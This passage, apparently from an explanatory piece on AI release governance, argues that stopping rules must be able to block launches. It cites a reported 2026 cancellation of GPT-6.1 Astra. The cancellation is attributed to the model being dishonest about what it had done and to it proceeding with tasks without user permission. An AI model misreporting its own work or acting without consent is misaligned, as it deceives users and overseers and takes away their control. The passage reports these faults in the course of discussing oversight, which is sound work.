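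A stopping rule must also be able to block a release. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it would block launches over problems such as deception even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was less lazy, but it wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission.
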